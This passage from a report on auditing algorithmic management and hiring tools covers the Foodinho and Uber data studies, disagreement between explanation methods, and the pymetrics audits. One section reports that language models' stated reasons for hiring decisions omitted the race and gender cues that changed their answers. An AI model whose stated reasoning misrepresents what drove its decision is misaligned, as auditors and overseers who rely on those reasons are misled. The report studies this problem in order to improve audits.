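The third demand would let workers, their representatives and public interest groups run the algorithm themselves, for instance in a separate copy of the system that has no effect on real jobs. A taxi platform could let users place imaginary drivers and passengers on a map and see who gets which offer. It would keep the three latest versions available so that a union could check whether an update had changed the results. Privacy International would prefer public access but accepts that a company may limit access to unions, academics and civil society groups, under a contract.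 It insists that these groups be able to repeat the tests, because one session would not show how next month's version behaves.

Privacy International calls these measures a necessary step but not a complete solution. The register is weak evidence because the company writes it. A test copy has the same weakness if it differs from the system in use. Workers therefore need some evidence that doesn't come from the company's own account.

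### Evidence without the employer's cooperation

One source of evidence is the data access request. Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives everyone the right to demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. A single driver's file shows only that driver's trips, but a few hundred files together can show how the company splits fares or whether pay has fallen. Because the files come from the company's own systems, they may also contain scores and categories that outsiders could not observe. The files can be hard to get, and the European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research reports that workers in all three countries it studied had trouble exercising their data rights.

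Workers can also donate the pay records they already have. *FairFare* (2025) analyses 76,625 rides from 45 drivers in the United States, collected with the help of labour organisers. Customers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 in base pay plus $2.82 in tips. Base pay was thus about 55% of the price, and the rest included fees as well as Uber's share. The rides date from January 2017 to November 2024, and Uber changed its pricing during that time, so the averages don't describe any one pay system. They were still useful to the organisers' campaign, and Binns and colleagues credit the project with influencing a Colorado law that requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

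*Gig2Gether* (2025) criticises an earlier tool for collecting only pay records, which limited what anyone could learn from it about workers' other problems. Pay records can also be hard to use. According to *FareShare* (2025), which presents a tool for estimating the wages drivers lose when a platform deactivates their accounts, gig companies typically provide information such as screenshots of receipts, which organisers must then turn into usable data.

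The remaining method is to examine the work app. Researchers run it on a phone they control, record what it collects and where it sends the data, and compare this with what the company has told its workers. They may also read parts of the app's code. This can reveal that an app reports a courier's position after the shift has ended, but not what happens to the data on the company's servers.

According to the digital rights group EFF, the European Trade Union Confederation recommends that unions learn to analyse the logs they obtain in disputes and consider investing in "counter apps". One such app, UberCheats, checked whether Uber had paid drivers for the full distance they drove.

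### Foodinho and the couriers' app

The Foodinho case shows what workers' allies and a regulator can each find out. The Garante first inspected the company in July 2019. In June 2021 it issued an order finding that the notice to riders hadn't mentioned the automated scoring that decided who booked slots first, and that riders had no adequate way to get a human review or contest a decision. The Garante told Foodinho to check regularly that its algorithms were fair and accurate, and to prevent discriminatory use of customer ratings.

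Foodinho challenged the order, and a Milan court annulled it in April 2022, finding the €2.6 million fine excessive. According to the law firm Portolano Cavallo, the court put the fine at 7.29% of the company's annual worldwide turnover. Italy's highest court overturned that judgment in September 2023, and the order became final when Foodinho didn't take the case back to the lower court.

By then a second investigation was under way. In October 2022 a courier died after a road accident while making a delivery in Florence. Two days after the accident, his account received a message saying that Glovo had deactivated it because he had broken the terms and conditions. The company blamed human error. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), an employee had deactivated the account by hand, but the system sent the same message at every change of status, whatever the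 reason. The message also made every deactivation sound final, although a courier could ask the company to reverse it. In 2022 the company deactivated 6,369 accounts and recorded 53,861 temporary blocks.

The inspectors also obtained the formula for the excellence score, which by 2023 had four inputs from a courier's last 28 days of activity. The weights varied by city. These are the ones for Florence:

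| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 33% |
| Work in high-demand hours, usually weekend dinners | 17% |
| Booked slots the courier missed | 5% |

The list of inputs doesn't show that the company rescaled each value so that the lowest in the city became 0 and the highest became 5. If values in a city ranged from 4 to 5, a courier with a 4.2 would end up with 1. A courier's score could therefore drop because colleagues had worked more, and the courier would not find the cause in their own record. In November 2023 a Palermo court held that every input except customer ratings was discriminatory.

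Independent researchers were meanwhile studying the couriers' app. *Exercising workers' rights in algorithmic management systems* (Agosti, Bronowicka and colleagues, 2023) presents their work as a model of cooperation between unions, technical analysts and data protection authorities. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* describes two main findings. The app sent couriers' locations and personal data to outside companies even when the couriers weren't working. It also contained a rating that matched none of the scores Glovo showed to couriers, including the excellence score. The researchers called this a hidden rating, and AlgorithmWatch reported that it was active and measured performance. Glovo declined to comment on it.

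The researchers gave their findings to the Garante. On 7 July 2023 the Garante received a report about the app, but it didn't name the sender in its decision. Inspectors returned to the company at the end of that month and confirmed the finding about location. The app had systematically passed on couriers' positions outside working hours without their knowledge, and until 22 August 2023 it did so even when it wasn't active.

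The hidden rating was harder to interpret. The company first told the inspectors that it didn't know what the field meant, then said it was left over from an old version, had been unused since 2021, and gave every courier the same value of 4.5. The inspectors looked up the field and saw 4.5. A rating that is the same for everyone can't be used to rank couriers, so the company's account is plausible and AlgorithmWatch's is probably wrong.

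But the inspectors also found a separate table of ratings calculated from customers' feedback. The company said it used these only in countries with a different business model, although the system generated them for couriers in Italy too. It also said it didn't use "bad rating" as a reason to block or deactivate accounts in Italy, but the Garante found in the company's records that operators had disconnected couriers for that reason. The researchers had been right that the app held a rating no courier could see, but it took people with access to the servers to find out what the rating did.

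The €5 million fine followed in November 2024. According to Eurofound (2024), the Garante ordered Foodinho to rewrite its deactivation messages, assign trained staff to verify the algorithms' decisions, and show an icon on the courier's phone whenever GPS was active. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches* reports that the company chose to pay the fine at a reduced rate and not contest the measures, and that the Garante gave it 90 more days to comply.

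The next dispute was over the company's records. Four riders had sued Foodinho in Milan for recognition as employees and for back pay from 2019 to 2025, and the judge asked for documents on shifts and the incentive system. In January 2026, Foodinho's general manager for Italy told the court that the company had been deleting its historical shift data since 19 May 2025, on its privacy officer's instructions. LaPresse reports that the company linked the deletion to the end of the incentive system, and that the riders' lawyers called this implausible because Foodinho had produced such data in a similar case. The company offered to settle for 13.5% of what the riders claimed.

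The Garante's 2024 decision had criticised Foodinho for keeping many kinds of courier data for ten years without a specific reason, so the regulator wanted shorter storage. But that didn't mean the company had to delete records relevant to pay claims. Whether or not it had to, couriers who had requested their files before May 2025 would still have had copies.

### What Uber drivers' data showed

Binns and colleagues knew of only one earlier large-scale audit based on data access requests, OpenSCHUFA, which examined a German credit score. They carried out their own study at Oxford with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. It covers 258 drivers in the UK and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers wanted to know what had happened since Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by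 that summer. Until then, Uber had kept a fixed percentage of each fare. Afterwards, it set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip, stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, and barred them from asking.

Each driver authorised Worker Info Exchange to request the data. A typical response contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems. The researchers, drivers and organisers worked out together what the fields meant. Payments and trips had no common identifier, so the researchers matched them by time. They could then calculate what proportion of the fare Uber took and compare hourly pay before and after the change.

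| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay including waiting, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay excluding waiting, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| What Uber kept per driver hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, and leave out fuel, insurance and other costs. Hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it doesn't. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for jobs than driving passengers. Among the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and the other 21 earned more.

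The mean share supports Uber's public statement that its cut had stayed stable, but averaging the percentages hides the fact that Uber took a larger percentage of expensive fares. If it kept 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, the average rate would be 25%, yet Uber would keep £13 of the £40, or 32.5%. On some real trips it took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

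The 38% increase in the last row of the table is the least reliable figure. It compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024. The researchers say Uber's commission was still 20% in 2020, and although they adjusted pay for inflation, they don't mention doing the same for these amounts. Some of the increase would probably have appeared without dynamic pricing.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether pay had become less predictable. They trained models on one year's trips, using more than 60 details of each trip, such as distance and time of day, to predict another year's pay. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Training on 2021 data predicted 2022 pay well, with a score of 0.84, but training on 2022 data gave a score of −54 for 2023 pay. The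 researchers conclude that what drivers had learned about good times and places may no longer help them.

Their full results are less clear. Models trained on data from 2017 and from 2019 both scored 0.83 on 2024 data, which is odd if dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless. A score as extreme as −54 could mean that a field in the data had changed meaning, and the researchers report that at least one did in February 2022. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024, so drivers could presumably learn the new patterns in time.

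The study also cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed in the same period. Drivers blamed the longer waits on an influx of new recruits. The finding about Uber's share is firmer, because Uber sets that share itself.

### Volunteers and missing records

Uber could object that 258 volunteers don't represent its roughly 100,000 UK drivers. People who sign up with a campaigning organisation may already have had problems with the company. The volunteers were also younger, with 58% under 40, compared with 32% of all private hire drivers in London. But a 2019 study co-written by an Uber employee put the share of Uber's drivers under 40 at 52%.

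Following the same drivers over time deals with part of this objection, because volunteers who always earned less than others would have done so before the change too. But the responses arrived between October 2023 and December 2024, after the change, and drivers whose pay had just fallen had more reason to join. The finding that 93 of 114 drivers lost out may therefore not hold for all drivers. Selection matters much less for the finding that Uber sometimes took over half the fare, which is true of those trips whoever drove them. One driver had already suspected this after a passenger mentioned paying £64 for a trip that had earned the driver £32.

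Missing records are harder to deal with, since the company decides what its files contain. Uber's responses didn't include passenger fares for February 2022 to February 2023, so the researchers couldn't compare Uber's share immediately before and after dynamic pricing began. Uber has the complete data and could publish the comparison if it thought the volunteers' figures were misleading. Around the end of 2024, it began showing drivers a weekly average of its share, but not its share of each trip. It also calculates the average differently from the researchers.

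### Privacy, labour and expertise

Some of the drivers' files covered almost a decade of work, trip by trip. Pooling them creates a new collection of sensitive data that could interest a hacker or a court. Worker Info Exchange did the first processing in its own office, on a laptop that only one senior member of staff could use. The researchers received the data without names and with scrambled driver numbers, which Worker Info Exchange, but not the researchers, could trace back to a person. A small union may struggle to match these precautions. Privacy International proposes a test environment with invented drivers, which would avoid the problem for questions that don't depend on real people's pay.

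The project took two years, and Binns and colleagues say it would have been impossible without Worker Info Exchange's long effort to organise drivers. Getting a response often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. Binns and colleagues advise other researchers not to use mass requests lightly, and think regulation or collective agreements should also oblige platforms to disclose more. This is an argument for Privacy International's register, because companies could quickly publish information that takes volunteers months to reconstruct.

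Workers would still need analysts. Drivers knew that waiting counted as work and suspected that Uber's cut had grown, but measuring waiting time or Uber's cut meant joining dozens of tables. Expertise matters even more when the company presents its own expert evidence. Foodinho gave the Garante an expert report as evidence that people, not software, decided on deactivations. When the inspectors read the database query behind the report, they found that it selected only records containing an operator's email address, so the sample excluded any account the software had deactivated by itself.

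## Whether explanations help auditors find faults

Foodinho's expert report looked like evidence until inspectors read the database query behind it. An explanation of a model has a similar weakness, because it comes from a procedure that somebody chose. Supporters of expert access to a system's internals treat explanations as evidence. If Shapley values attribute most of a rejection to a career gap, for example, the auditor knows where to look. Sceptics answer that an explanation can be plausible but misdescribe how the model works, and that an auditor who believes it may stop looking. Researchers have tested both the explanations and the people who read them.

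### Two explanations of one decision

One way to test explanations is to apply several methods to the same decision and see whether the results match. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each input raised or lowered the prediction.

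Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a hiring tool rejected an applicant. One ranks the career gap as most important, then distance from the site, then experience, and shows only experience raising the score. The other ranks distance as most important, then the gap, then experience, and shows all three lowering the score.

| Measure | What it compares | Value in the example |
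|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top inputs that appear in both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same direction | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
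| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of inputs in the same order | 2 of 3 |

They then compared six methods on models for tables, text and images. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, alter the inputs and record how the output changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to altered copies of one case, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The other four use gradients.

The methods agreed least on text, where a hiring auditor would most need them to agree. On the COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, partly because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven inputs, and any two such lists share at least three. Conflicts were generally stronger on credit data with 20 inputs. On a model that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same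 rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. Résumés are also text, and are much longer than the news items.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of explanations each to find out how people choose between explanations that conflict. The participants said 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer, and one of the gradient methods only 7% of the time. Their most common reasons were that a method was newer or had better theory behind it (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Relying on intuition seems especially risky in an audit, since the surprising explanation may be the one that reveals the fault.

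The best-known figure in Krishna and colleagues' study is based on only the 14 people who said they met such conflicts at work. Of these, 12 (86%) described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving the conflicts.

### Why the methods conflict

Some of these conflicts are harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods often compute different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. The example above could be such a case. Suppose the tool adds 0.03 to the score for each year of experience, and the applicant has two years while the average applicant has six. A gradient method gives experience +0.03, because another year would raise the score. The Shapley value is 0.03 × (2 − 6) = −0.12, because the applicant has less experience than average. An auditor would be mistaken to call either number wrong.

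*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a short procedure for when two methods disagree. The auditor first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way. Next, the auditor compares how the methods fill in unknown inputs and what baseline they use, then reruns each method with more computation to see how much of the difference is sampling error. The disagreement is real only if a difference remains after these checks. Correlated inputs are a common cause of apparent disagreement, because marginal and conditional methods then give different results. *GRANITE* (2026) gives an example where this happens even for an input with a plain linear effect.

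A more serious problem arises when the auditor can't explain the vendor's model directly and builds a copy. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions can have substantially different explanations. The explanations mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between types, such as tree-based and linear models. An auditor could therefore build a copy that reproduces every score and still get the wrong account of how the vendor's model reaches them. Barach's itemised explanations come from a linear copy of the scoring system, so they could be wrong in this way even where the copy fits well.

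*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, calls strong disagreement between explanation methods a warning signal. It adds that methods in close agreement can still all be wrong.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that explanations of Amazon's abandoned résumé screener would have attributed its scores to neutral inputs, such as technical skills, and concealed the gender signal. This prediction may be too pessimistic, because the screener marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and a word-by-word explanation might well have listed that word.

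### The reasons a language model gives

A language model can also write out reasons for its decision. Researchers call such reasons faithful if they reflect what influenced the answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models' reasons for hiring decisions were faithful. They changed the names on 111 real information technology résumés to signal race and gender, then asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every request included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

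The instructions seemed to work when the models were given only a résumé and a simple request, and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. In some tests they also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The table shows the racial gaps with details from Meta's careers page.

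| Models | What the request contained | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Company details, yes or no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| The same three | Company details, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Company details, reasoning, top 10% only | The gap returned |
| Mistral Small 24B | Company details | 11 points, up from 2 |

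The largest gap in the main results was 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused them, but removing it left gaps of similar size. Nobody could have predicted from the simple test which combination of details would bring out the bias, so an auditor should test with the employer's actual instructions.

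Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning never acknowledged it, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have passed the model.

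This doesn't show that the models were hiding anything. A name could influence an answer without appearing in the written reasoning, and the models had instructions to disregard race. Some of the 63 changes may also be noise, though noise wouldn't produce a gap that consistently favours one group. Whatever the cause, a model's failure to mention race in its stated reasons is almost no evidence that race played no part.

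Changing the models' internals was more informative. Like Cyberey and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender in the activations, here of four open models. But instead of pushing the activations along a direction to measure a model's sensitivity, they held them at a neutral point during each hiring decision, so that the model could no longer use that signal:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

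Here v is the original set of activations, u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1.

The best evidence that Karvonen and Marks had found the cause comes from another test, in which they removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. An explanation that listed "Morehouse" would not show whether the model was responding to race or to the college's reputation. But the same edit, computed from other texts that signalled race openly, also shrank this gap, which suggests that race was the cause.

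The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It also requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on the three commercial models. Most of their requests lacked detailed job descriptions, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Vohra and Ravikiran, using different tests, found no significant gaps between groups in newer models. An auditor today should repeat the experiment rather than assume a 12-point gap.

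Explanations drawn from a model's internals may also be more useful than its stated reasons. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) set a task in which a judge had to decide whether a model had learned from toxic comments, given a list of the internal features that influenced it most. Adding features made the list more informative, but only up to three. The judge was another language model, so the result shows that the list contained the information needed, but not that a person would use it well.

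### Reviewers who know about the bias

An accurate explanation helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. The largest experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

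About a third of them decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so users of the generic AI could see a minus next to "female". Gaudeul and colleagues also warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

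The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without AI slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, while the generic AI led its users to discriminate against women and Italian applicants. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

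The experiment cannot show whether explanations made things better or worse, because everyone who had an AI also had explanations. Participants already knew which AI could discriminate, so detection wasn't the difficulty. They also had a reason to go along with it, since most would have earned more by following either AI every time. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. An auditor might do better with the same screen, because an auditor's job is to report discrimination even when that hurts the company.

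### Experiments that varied the explanations

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared people with and without explanations. They asked 350 members of the public to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model they had deliberately biased against women. The model used gender directly for some participants. For others, it used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

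Explanations helped people notice the bias when gender was on the list, but not when a college stood in for it. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women than people who didn't. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped participants rationalise the model's advice. They then told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule, and told those who had seen colleges that models can also discriminate through stand-ins. Among people who had seen colleges, those with explanations now recognised the unfairness more often and accepted more women. Those without explanations did not make fairer decisions, even when the researchers also told them which colleges were associated with women.

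This suggests that auditors should measure the gap and find out which inputs are correlated with sex before they read the explanations. Participants in the first round had seen only ten applicants each, so hardly any of them could have measured a gap.

People who are more suspicious of an AI's decisions aren't necessarily better at spotting its mistakes. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022) examines when people overrule an AI. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants in that study overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted inputs relevant to the task, but those overrides were no more accurate. A word associated with gender can look suspicious in an explanation whether or not it led to a wrong decision.

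Newer studies suggest that explanations can either help or mislead people who are judging a model. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested charts of how much each input contributed to a model's overall bias in parole decisions, and found the improvement its title describes. These charts describe groups, which may be why they helped. But the experimenters made them with random numbers because they had no access to the real model. The experiment therefore can't show that such charts would be accurate, only that people respond to them. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports that material designers add to an explanation to raise trust can win support for a model that discriminates. Whoever designs the explanation can therefore influence how people judge the model, which is a reason not to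 leave the design to the vendor.

### Reviewers without explanations

Reviewers who get no explanation do badly too. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people pick three of five candidates for an interview, with four minutes per job. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two of another race. For well-paid jobs, people working without AI chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the two of another race. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices in some conditions.

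These participants followed the AI far more closely than the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment did. The two groups differed in experience, pay and task, so the reason is unclear. Both experiments teach auditors that a recruiter who reviews every recommendation is not a reliable safeguard. Auditors should therefore calculate selection rates after the recruiter's review as well as before it.

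People do better when they can see results for whole groups. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard with four measures of fairness, including the impact ratio, for a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They planted biases in 10,000 invented candidate records and asked 35 personnel staff and 35 job seekers to choose a characteristic and find its most disadvantaged group. Of the 70, 42 named the right group, 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong.

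Participants' scores on a test of how well they understood the measures didn't predict who found the bias, but time spent on the task did. The median score was only 43% after using the dashboard. People who already knew fairness measures felt more confident but scored little better. The measures are easy to confuse. Even Verheyden and colleagues write at one point that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, although by their own definition a low one does. A person can find the worst-off group on such a dashboard without knowing why it is worst off, and only ten participants used the page meant to help with causes.

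### Checks before an explanation counts as evidence

A model's builder can make post-hoc explanations misleading, so auditors should compute their own instead of accepting the vendor's. They should run these on the deployed model, not a copy.

The auditor should also use several methods and choose them before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor can too easily keep the explanation that matches intuition, as many of Krishna and colleagues' participants did. The report should include any disagreements between methods that remain after the checks in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, because a reader who sees only one explanation can't know that another method gave a different answer.

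Changing the inputs is the most important check, because it uses the model's own scores and works even when every explanation method is wrong. The change has to match the explanation being tested. To check the gradient in the earlier example, the auditor adds one year of experience to the application and expects the score to rise by 0.03. To check the Shapley value, the auditor replaces the applicant's two years with the average of six and expects a rise of 0.12. In a model where inputs interact, the second check is less exact, and the auditor needs to repeat it on many applications.

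Comparing outputs also seems to help people without technical training find harms. In *WeAudit* (2025), a study of image generators, users often found harms this way, and 74% of their 164 reports compared the results of different prompts.

### Which questions need an explanation

Auditors can measure some faults directly, without an explanation. They can compare selection rates to see whether a tool advances men more often than women, run stability tests to see whether it scores a résumé differently in another file format, and submit matched applications to see whether a changed name alters its answer. Karvonen and Marks used matched applications to find the gaps in the models they tested, and the models' own reasons would have led an auditor away from those gaps.

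Explanations become useful when the auditor has found a gap but has too many possible causes to test one by one, or when the auditor has to settle a single disputed decision. A wrong suggestion then wastes only a few hundred queries. For a language model that reads whole résumés, editing the model's internals can help separate causes that are hard to separate from outside, such as a college's reputation and the race of its students.

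Explanations are least useful as proof that a tool is fair. A list of seemingly legitimate inputs may include a proxy for sex, and a model's written reasons may omit that an applicant's name changed the decision. An auditor who is given either as a defence still has to measure the selection rates.

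## What a passed audit proves: two studies of one hiring system

Even an auditor who measures selection rates has to decide whose rates to measure. Two academic teams chose differently for the same hiring tool, built by the vendor pymetrics. In 2020, auditors from Northeastern University examined how the company tested its models for adverse impact before release, and the company passed the audit. In 2026, another team published an analysis of those models' recommendations for real applicants. They found adverse impact on Black applicants at about one in ten of the positions with enough data.

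### From games to a recommendation

pymetrics doesn't judge applicants by their résumés. They play at least 12 short online games, which the company says reveal traits such as risk tolerance, processing speed and altruism. In a 2021 paper, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company turned this play into a recommendation:

1. An analyst asked the employer what the job involved and how it measured good performance.
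2. Typically 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers in that job played the games.
3. A data scientist drew a comparison group from pymetrics' database of past players, to stand in for likely applicants.
4. Software trained a model to tell the two groups apart. The code that the auditors saw used 64 measurements of how people played.
5. The data scientist tested the model for adverse impact on a third group, usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race.
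6. Applicants played the games, and the model scored how closely they resembled the best performers. By default, it did not recommend anyone below the 50th percentile, and it highly recommended those from the 70th percentile up.

The model therefore gives higher scores to people who play like the employer's current staff. If most of the staff are white, it may learn to favor habits that are more common among white players. The fifth step checks for this. pymetrics used test data with equal numbers of people from each racial group and calculated impact ratios at both cut-off scores. A model had to reach 0.8 at both. If no model was both fair and accurate enough, the analyst could go back to the employer and choose different staff for the model to learn from, or else the company released no model.

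pymetrics said it also retested its models every year on the people who had actually applied, and replaced any model that failed.

### A paid audit with a public contract

This was a cooperative audit, a term the Northeastern team introduced, and pymetrics paid for it. The auditors considered working for free to avoid an obvious conflict of interest. But they worried about setting a precedent that only people with other income could follow, and graduate students were doing part of the work.

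The auditors tried to limit the conflict of interest. Pymetrics paid the university through a grant, in full, before they delivered their findings. They posted the contract, budget and work plan online. They didn't tell the company which tests they would run, and they could publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix the problem.

pymetrics still had a say in the scope. Both sides agreed beforehand that the auditors would not question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness, or examine combinations such as Black women. In their own report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, removed the description of how the models are trained, at the company's request, though the 2021 paper contains a version without the trade secrets. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of that paper. It states that they did not write or alter the audit's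 methods or results.

The auditors got internal manuals and the source code, which they examined on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided. They also got eight "notebooks", the files in which data scientists build and test a model step by step. One was blank, and seven came from finished projects. They received the data for one of those projects and spent most of their time on it. Because pymetrics had selected the files, the auditors watched an employee train and release a model to confirm that the code they had read was the code in use.

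The auditors didn't use explanation methods such as LIME or SHAP because they had the code and the training data and considered the models interpretable. Explanations of why a model preferred one player to another would also have done little to answer their main question, which was whether pymetrics tested its models properly.

### Five questions and a pass

| Question | What the auditors did | Result |
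|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the manuals describe? | Read the code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models take race or sex as an input? | Checked which data went into training | No, and no obvious stand-ins such as postcodes |
| Could an employer trick pymetrics into releasing a biased model? | Invented training data, for instance with too many white men | Every attempt failed |
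| Could an employee release a biased model, by mistake or on purpose? | Examined the release procedure | The software doesn't prevent it, but a second data scientist reviews a checklist of over 100 questions |
| Do assumptions about the data distort the test? | Changed how the data were prepared | Not enough to matter |

The last question took the most work. Players sometimes skip a game, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than others. To test this method, the auditors took 8,120 players with complete data, deleted some of the values and filled them in again using seven methods. The median was the least accurate, but it hadn't hidden a failure. When the auditors repeated the adverse impact test with the six better methods, pymetrics' model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

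This part of the audit also found that between 18% and 33% of the comparisons between racial groups, depending on the statistical test, showed a significant difference in how people played. A model could therefore favour one group without being given anyone's race, and the test before release was the main protection against this.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they listed. They also wrote that its process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". The evidence supports that claim for the test data, which included only people who had applied to pymetrics' earlier clients and had answered a voluntary survey about their sex and race. Whether the models would also conform for a particular job's applicants depends on how similar those applicants are to the people in the test data, and the auditors said they could not check this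 directly.

The auditors considered the yearly retests on real applicants a reasonable safeguard against this problem. But the audit did not cover those retests, so the auditors relied on a procedure they had not examined to support the most doubtful assumption. The audit also did not cover models customised for particular employers or test whether the games predict performance at work.

### Four million real applications

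Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the models' recommendations, which the auditors had lacked. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The models recommended an average of 58.2% of applicants per position, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

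Under the contract, pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and could remove only confidential information. If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problems and have the paper describe its efforts, but the paper describes none. The researchers had to delete the data when the agreement ended and could not pass them on, which makes it hard for anyone else to check the results. Either side could end the agreement at 30 days' notice, and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data, so pymetrics could have cut the research short but could not have suppressed results the researchers already had.

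When the researchers pooled all the applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.525 ÷ 0.583, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. pymetrics' own researchers had published a similar result in 2023. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant.

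| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
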